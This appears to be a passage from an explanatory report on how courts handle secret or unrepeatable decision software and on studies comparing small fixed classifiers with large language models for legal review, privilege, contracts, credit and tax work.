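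The federal judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but let them go to trial on the claim that the district was denying them a fair procedure. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm for important decisions is unfair, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district settled, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

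The reasoning could apply to a public agency that uses a hosted copilot, because the vendor's secrecy would not excuse the agency. It does not directly help someone challenging a private lender or law firm, since the constitutional right to a fair procedure applies only against government. Courts have also allowed secret programs in public decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a risk score from a secret program when sentencing, partly because the defendant could check the answers and records used to produce it, but required written warnings about the score's limits.

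A New Jersey appeals court went further in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use a TrueAllele result, and the defence asked for the program's source code. The company objected that the code was a trade secret and offered an inspection on restrictive terms. It also said the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

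The court ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defendant has to show a particular need, and the judge considers how specific the request is, what expert support it has and how the company can protect its property. The prosecution had relied on studies validating TrueAllele, but the court wanted independent experts to be able to check that the code implemented the science correctly. The court had reason for concern because, in an earlier New York case, a defence expert who read another DNA program's code had found an undisclosed function that left some data out of the calculation.

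A year later, New York's highest court took the opposite view of the same software in *Wakefield*, accepting TrueAllele although the defence had not seen its source code. An opponent's access to source code can therefore depend on the state as much as on the program.

An order like the one in *Pickett* would also need adapting for a language model. Most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, and an expert can't learn much by reading billions of numbers. The expert would have to run the model, probably on the vendor's premises, with the serving software and settings used for the original decision. If the vendor has deleted the weights or changed the software, the court may have nothing useful to order.

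### Disclosing how a document review worked

In document review, lawyers often argue about how much of its method the producing side must reveal. Courts developed their approach for older software that learns from lawyers' labels. Many courts start from a Sedona Conference principle that the producing side is best placed to choose its own methods.

In *In re Biomet* (2013), a federal court in Indiana declined to make a manufacturer identify the documents it had used to train its software. The judge found no authority to order disclosure of irrelevant documents, but warned that an unexplained refusal to cooperate could make a court wonder what a party was hiding.

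A federal court in Illinois focused on results in its 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, which set up a 3,000-document test for reviews that used document-review software. The test used 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case reviewed them all without seeing the earlier decisions. The other side then received the results and any relevant documents the original review had missed, except privileged ones.

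This test would work equally well for a generative tool, since it compares the tool's decisions with a lawyer's and needs no replay. It also avoids the prompts, which are the most sensitive part of a generative review because telling the tool what to look for can reveal what the lawyers think the case is about.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright case in federal court in California, the writers' lawyers had questioned ChatGPT about their clients' books before suing and attached some of the answers to the complaint. OpenAI wanted the rest of the prompts and answers, including any that hurt the writers' case. The judge ruled that OpenAI could not have the unused prompts because they reflected the lawyers' opinions.

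In *Heppner*, by contrast, the court did not protect the executive's own exchanges with an AI tool, partly because no attorney was involved. A firm should therefore have its lawyers write or direct the review prompts and record that they did. Even then, a court might not protect the prompts, especially if the firm relies on them to show that the review was careful. A party normally can't use part of its protected material as evidence and withhold the part that gives it context.

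The model's name, version, settings, dates of use and overall test results reveal almost nothing about legal strategy, so the two sides can agree before the review to exchange them. The firm can keep the prompts in a sealed archive for the judge to inspect if a dispute arises. The agreement should also cover changes during the review. If the vendor replaces the model after 200,000 of 500,000 documents, a single test at the end could hide a much higher error rate among the documents reviewed before or after the replacement.

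### Testing a pinned classifier

An opponent who challenges a decision made with a pinned classifier can ask for the model file, the surrounding software, the recorded input and the log. With these, the opponent's expert can run the same tests as an auditor. The refused loan applicant's expert could remove her two missed payments from the input and check whether the model would have approved her. An expert in a discrimination case could run the same model file on thousands of past applications and compare the results for different groups.

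The lender may object that its model is a trade secret, or that applicants could manipulate their answers if they knew the weights. A protective order can address much of this concern by letting only the experts and lawyers see the model. A vendor's contract may forbid the lender from sharing the model file, so a lender that buys its model should negotiate permission for court-ordered inspection before using it.

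Privilege makes testing harder in the law firm's case, because the opposing expert can't replay the purchasing manager's email without the text the firm is withholding. The classifier's file may also be sensitive. If the firm trained the classifier on privileged emails, the file's list of weighted words could include the code name of a secret merger. The court could appoint a neutral expert to run the tests and report only the scores, or the judge could read the email, which would make the replay unnecessary.

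### Testing a copilot

An expert examining a copilot's answer starts with the log. If the log has little detail, the opponent can argue, as the judge found in *Weber*, that nobody knows how the answer came about. This argument is strong because the side offering expert evidence has to prove that the evidence is reliable, and the side claiming privilege has to prove that the privilege applies.

An opposing expert can find some errors without access to the model. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal court in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration that had been drafted with help from GPT-4o and cited articles that did not exist. The other side could discover this by searching for the articles.

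If the vendor still offers the model, the expert can send the recorded prompt many times and count how often it returns each verdict. The organisation will object, fairly, that the service may have changed since the decision. But that objection makes it hard for the organisation to also claim that a recent validation study proves the old decision sound.

An opponent can rerun the prompt until the model gives an answer that helps their case, and show the judge only that one. The organisation could do the same to defend a doubtful decision. A court should therefore require each side to disclose every run, including the prompt and the date.

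Cost often limits how much an expert can test. Ranson charged $770 an hour. At that rate, replaying a classifier for two eight-hour days would cost about $12,300, and reading all of TrueAllele's code at ten lines an hour would cost about $13 million. An expert would read only the parts that matter, but even a few weeks of work can cost more than the amount of a small loan. Federal judges also limit disclosure to what is proportionate to the case. A corporation in an antitrust suit may get a full inspection of a vendor's system, while a borrower who was refused a loan may get little more than the log.

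## What small fixed models gain and lose in accuracy

A lender or law firm that chooses a small fixed model makes its decisions easier to test in court, but it may get more of them wrong. Since 2025, researchers have compared small and large models on document review, contracts, compliance and credit. Compact classifiers mostly match the accuracy of large models when the categories are narrow and stable and thousands of labelled examples are available. Small language models often make different mistakes from compact classifiers, so their results should be considered separately.

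### Document relevance

The law firm Redgrave compared aiR for Review, a generative tool from Relativity, with a team of 24 people using Relativity's older software, a classifier that learns from reviewers' labels. The task was to find the relevant documents among 45,004 from a public archive on the opioid industry. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, an analyst's commentary on the study, reports that the generative tool found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team found 64% in 1,123 hours.

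In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that the two figures measure different things. The 64% counts only documents that the reviewers also marked as relevant, whereas the generative tool's figure has no such filter. The reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents considered relevant by the expert who set the standard. With the same filter, the generative tool's recall falls to 59.5%.

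Cormack and Grossman also trained a small classifier on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels, and it roughly matched the generative tool without any filter. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and training and running the classifier then took 8 seconds on ordinary hardware. The classifier ranks every document, so a firm can decide how many irrelevant ones it will accept to miss fewer relevant ones. The generative tool offered only two practical cut-offs. At the one that gave 88% recall, 29% of the documents it selected were relevant.

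Cormack and Grossman developed this type of classifier themselves. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so a modest difference could go unnoticed. At its stricter cut-off, the generative tool agreed with the expert somewhat more often than the classifier did. At the team's pace of roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour, labelling 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with the lawyer's 18. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for extra use. Their paper does not name the language model behind the tool, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model is still current.

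### Privilege

Arnold & Porter report that older classifiers have been less effective at finding privileged documents than relevant ones, and that many lawyers therefore still have people read every document. The words alone may not reveal who the people in an email are or why they are writing.

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested a related privilege that protects US officials' internal advice before a decision. Their data came from the Clinton White House and contained 4,502 sentences, of which 1,291 were privileged. They compared two language models with published results for BERT, a compact classifier that reads a whole sentence and returns a label. BERT learned from about 4,050 labelled sentences at a time, while the language models saw five examples at most. The table includes precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are privileged, and F1,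 which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Privileged sentences missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73% | 71% | 0.72 | about 370 | about 340 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, best prompt | 54% | 80% | 0.65 | about 260 | about 870 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain prompt | 55% | 81% | 0.66 | about 250 | about 840 |

BERT made the fewest mistakes in total but missed more privileged sentences than any other model. Qwen becomes the better choice if one missed sentence does more harm than about 4.6 false alarms. A law firm would probably accept that many false alarms to avoid one miss, because it can correct a false alarm by rereading the sentence but may not be able to undo a disclosure. The firm could also lower BERT's threshold to catch more privileged sentences, but the study does not show which model would then do better.

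The gap was wider on the hardest batch of documents, where BERT found 57% of the privileged sentences, Qwen 75% and Gemini 83%. BERT's overall results may also be too favourable, because sentences from the same official's files appeared in both its training and test data. Qwen needed careful instructions and found only 46% when given a plain question. Google has since released newer Flash models, so a current hosted model might do better than Gemini did here.

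### Contracts and financial disclosures

*Text to Trust* (2025), a test on unfair clauses in terms of service, reports an F1 of about 0.89 for two compact classifiers, BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. SaulLM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model for legal text, had an F1 of 0.84. It found 97.5% of the unfair clauses, but only 73.6% of the clauses it flagged were unfair.

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Olava Extract, a specialised language model, could extract 26 kinds of information from contracts, such as the parties, governing law and notice period. Olava Extract was trained on 89,517 labels that a large model generated. The test used 508 items that lawyers had labelled in 24 contracts.

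| Model | F1 | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.842 | $0.018 in a batch, $0.147 one at a time |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.820 | $0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.817 | $0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.779 | $0.262 |

Olava's maker ran the test, and a lead of 0.022 on 508 items could easily be due to chance. All three rivals in the table now have successors. Olava also may not be small in the usual sense. It is a mixture-of-experts model, its maker calls it small by counting only the parameters used for each token, and the test ran on two high-end server GPUs. The result is still useful to a firm that wants to keep its own copy of a model, because hosted models had no clear advantage.

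In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) gave models short passages that contradicted themselves and asked which of 11 types of contradiction each contained. For example, a policy might require safety training for all staff and then make it voluntary for some. A classifier with 300 million parameters, trained on 4,158 labelled examples, was right 61.9% of the time. GPT-5.4, which received definitions and one example of each type, scored 61.3%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.0% with the same instructions and 61.5% after training on the same examples as the classifier. Training took about 4 minutes for the classifier and 50 minutes for Qwen.

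These top scores are effectively tied on the 1,782 test passages. A tool that is wrong 38% of the time should not make decisions by itself. Language models wrote and labelled all the passages, which had a median length of about 87 words, so the scores may not carry over to real company reports. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and a newer one might do better.

On simpler tasks, the main advantage of a compact classifier is its lower cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT-type classifiers with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news topics and similar texts, with 25,000 to 560,000 training examples. The classifiers were at least as accurate and cost 10 to 100 times less to run. Both large models are now out of date, but any firm can repeat the cost calculation at current prices.

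### Credit

Credit data is mostly numbers in a table, where conventional models have long done well. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) used records of 30,000 credit card clients, 22% of whom had defaulted. A random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, was trained on 24,000 of them. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model but not Anthropic's strongest, was given 12 examples. When comparing a client who defaulted with one who did not, the forest ranked the defaulter as riskier 79% of the time, and Claude did so 72% of the time.

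Claude caught 47% of the defaulters, compared with 37% for the forest, mainly because it flagged more people. Among the 2,000 test clients, it caught about 44 more defaulters and wrongly flagged about 107 more reliable clients. A lender can make a forest more cautious by giving defaulters extra weight in training. In a separate test on 6,000 clients, a forest trained this way caught at least 56% of defaulters and had an F1 of 0.54, slightly above Claude's best (0.53).

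Datta and Prahallad recommend giving the forest's prediction to the language model. Doing so raised Claude's ranking score to 78%. But Claude then makes the final decision, so the lender gives up repeatability for an F1 of 0.52, no better than that of the reweighted forest. Adding Claude's answers to the forest's inputs made no difference. Claude received only the columns of data that the forest used, so the study doesn't test whether Claude could find something useful in an applicant's letters.

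A lender may lose more accuracy by insisting on a simple formula than by refusing to use an LLM. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, as often the strongest method, while logistic regression, the weighted sum in the earlier loan example, remains an important reference for regulators. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compared the two using the KS statistic, the largest gap at any threshold between the share of defaulters and the share of reliable borrowers that a model flags. The gap was 40 points for gradient boosting and 29 for logistic regression.

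### Where small models fall behind

Many compact classifiers can process only about 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, so they have trouble with long documents. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) trained one with 560 million parameters to judge whether a chatbot's reply gave legal advice or only general information, but had to truncate 54% of the replies. The classifier's agreement with two human annotators was 0.49 and 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Not every model a firm can run itself has this length limit, since Olava processed whole contracts.

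A shortage of labelled examples, the usual difficulty with a new rule, also contributed to that result. In *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained compact classifiers to match legal requirements with the text meant to satisfy them. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on EU data protection law, with 362,317 training pairs, but 0.55 on the US health privacy law HIPAA, with 394 pairs. The language models they tested did worse, but these had at most 3 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how a large model would do.

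A large model does not need thousands of labeled examples, because a lawyer can describe a new rule in the prompt, but the results may still be poor. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* cites earlier research in which prompted language models did worse on categories that researchers had invented for a study than on established ones.

Rare issues cause a similar shortage. If an issue appears in 0.3% of documents, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about six examples. Software that chooses promising documents for people to label can find more, but only if the firm already knows the issue exists.

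Size makes the most difference when an answer takes several steps. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) tested models on parts of the exam for European patent attorneys. The best OpenAI model scored 82%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% to 55%. Both models are now old, and neither reached 90%, which the researchers took as the professional standard.

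### Six hundred errors or four hundred

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applications and can choose between two models. A fixed model gets 6% wrong, which is the same 600 every time. A large model with varying answers gets 4% wrong, or about 400 per run. The result for each applicant depends on how the errors overlap, as in this invented example:

| Applicants | Fixed model | Varying model | Better off with |
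|---|---|---|---|
| 9,300 | Right | Right | No difference |
| 200 | Wrong | Wrong on every run | No difference |
| 100 | Wrong | Right on every run | Varying model |
| 300 | Wrong | Right half the time | Varying model |
| 100 | Right | Right half the time | Fixed model |

In an average run, the varying model correctly decides 250 cases that the fixed model would get wrong, and wrongly decides 50 that the fixed model would get right. Most applicants whose decision depends on which model is used should therefore prefer the varying one. But the 50 applicants it gets wrong have a particular complaint, because another run might have decided their cases correctly.

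Two runs of the varying model share 300 errors, and each adds about 100 of its own, so they differ on about 200 decisions. The lender can find close calls by running every application five times and looking for disagreement. This will identify about 375 of the 400 unstable cases, which the lender can send to staff. If staff decide 90% of them correctly, about 250 errors remain, including the 200 stable errors that rerunning cannot reveal.

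The lender could also have staff review the 375 applications closest to the fixed model's threshold. If a third of those were errors, about 510 errors would remain. Even if all 375 were errors, about 260 would remain. The varying model still leaves fewer errors for the same amount of human work, although it needs 50,000 runs instead of 10,000.

Errors with a common cause are easier to correct in the fixed model. Suppose an audit finds that 150 of the model's 600 errors involve self-employed people whose income the model undercounts. The lender can correct the model, run the old and new versions on all 10,000 applications, and list exactly whose decisions change, including people the lender refused last year. With the varying model, the list would also include about 200 people whose decisions changed by chance.

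But someone has to discover the pattern first, and a standard check may miss it. In the Redgrave study, the team's own quality check indicated that the team had found 100% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was 64%. Cameron explains that each document a reviewer wrongly rejected dropped out of the results and went back into the classifier's training data as an example of an irrelevant document. The check could not detect this because it sampled only what the team had set aside. An independent expert can detect such errors by reading a random sample of all the documents.

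The two-point advantage is an assumption that favours the large model. The measured difference was close to zero on document relevance and financial disclosures, and a fixed model with the same error rate would be easier to defend.

### A large model that labels the training data

Some designs use distillation, in which a large "teacher" model labels thousands of examples and a small "student" model learns from them. The organisation then freezes the student and uses only the student for decisions. Olava's developers produced its training labels this way and used a panel of language models to filter out bad labels.

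People should still label the test cases. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) explains that if the teacher labels them too, the score measures only how well the student agrees with the teacher. A student that copied all the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score.

An experiment outside regulated work shows that student models copy their teacher's mistakes. *CHSM8* (2026) used a 31-billion-parameter model to describe the playing style in chess games, then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on its labels. The facts of the game contradicted 4.7% of the teacher's labels and 4.5% of the student's. Because the student used greedy decoding, it agreed with the teacher slightly more than the teacher agreed with itself on a second run. Distillation had therefore removed most of the randomness but kept the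 errors. A repaired version reduced the error rate to 0.5%.

A distilled language model may still sample its answers. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) trained one 0.6-billion-parameter student model on 6,567 to 12,765 labels, depending on the task, and then sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, as the model's developer recommends.

The labelling also remains unrepeatable, so running the teacher again would produce slightly different labels and therefore a slightly different student. The firm can still replay a decision, because that needs only the frozen student. It should keep the labels, the prompt and the name of the teacher so that it can audit how the student learned a mistake.

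### A large model that writes the rules

When a decision follows written rules, a large model can turn those rules into an ordinary program. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) did this with US tax forms. A language model writes a separate small function for each box on a form, using the official instructions. The system runs the program on practice returns with known answers, finds the boxes that come out wrong, and asks the model to rewrite only those. It then freezes the code and tests it on accountants' returns that the model has not seen. The table gives the share of returns with every answer correct.

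| Model | Calculates the return itself | The same, with web search | Writes code once | Writes and repairs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | Not reported | Not reported | 0% | 0% |

These models are recent, so their low scores for direct calculation aren't due to outdated technology. The best program was repeatable and far more accurate than the model that wrote it. Drafting a program needs a large model, since the small one failed completely. A simpler repair method worked better for both Claude models, raising their scores to 95% and 92.5%.

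The test set had 51 returns, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.7% at 95% confidence. There could also be mistakes in the handling of unusual tax situations that appear in neither set. For comparison, Han and colleagues note that the US tax authority spent $16 million and more than two years building its Direct File system.

Drafting is the only step here that can't be reliably repeated, because a second attempt could produce a different program. Once the organisation has approved a program, anyone can rerun it or read the function for a disputed box. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) recommends the same division of work. It found that GPT-4o, now an old model, could help translate tax law into code but needed expert guidance to detect a known inconsistency in the law.

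### A large model that extracts the facts

Many cases arrive as free text, which a tax program can't read. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests a design in which a language model turns the description of a case into formal facts, such as a person's income and marital status. A program in the logic language Prolog then applies the tax rules to those facts. If the generated code fails its checks, the system gives no answer and leaves the case to a person.

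In *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases and wrong in 24% when it calculated the tax itself. With rules that people had written in Prolog, the system was right in 50%, wrong in 2%, and gave no answer in 48%. The same change took OpenAI's o3 from 56% right and 44% wrong to 68% right and 7% wrong. Both models are now out of date. The Prolog design suits an organisation where errors are expensive and staff can handle the unanswered cases.

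Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed numbers in the tax rules and the cases, and found that combined systems handled the changes better than language models alone. They found signs that some models had memorised the well-known test cases, which would inflate their scores on the originals. In a combined system, someone can update a threshold by editing one line of the program, without collecting new labels.

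When a language model extracts the facts, that step remains unrepeatable, and the fixed rules carry any variation in it through to the decision. In the privilege example, a language model could read the purchasing manager's email and report whether it asks for legal advice, and the small classifier could use that answer to score the email. If the model answers yes, the score is 0.57 and the firm withholds the email, but if it answers no on another run, the score is 0.38 and the firm hands the email over. The firm can save the extracted facts with the decision, so an expert can repeat the calculation exactly and check each fact against the email.

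### Close calls and explanations

An organisation can also let a small model decide most cases and send only the uncertain ones to a large model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) did this with survey responses, using a compact classifier and GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. The design has a weakness for regulated decisions, because the large model's answers are not repeatable and it handles the close calls that people are most likely to challenge. Sending those cases to a person avoids this but costs more.

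A lender can instead make every decision with the fixed model and use a language model only to write out the reasons. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, language models described the factors behind a gradient boosting model's predictions. They named a factor wrongly in one of 1,500 outputs and listed the factors in the right order in every valid output. The wording of a refusal letter could still differ between runs, but a simple program can check that the letter lists the right factors before the lender sends it.
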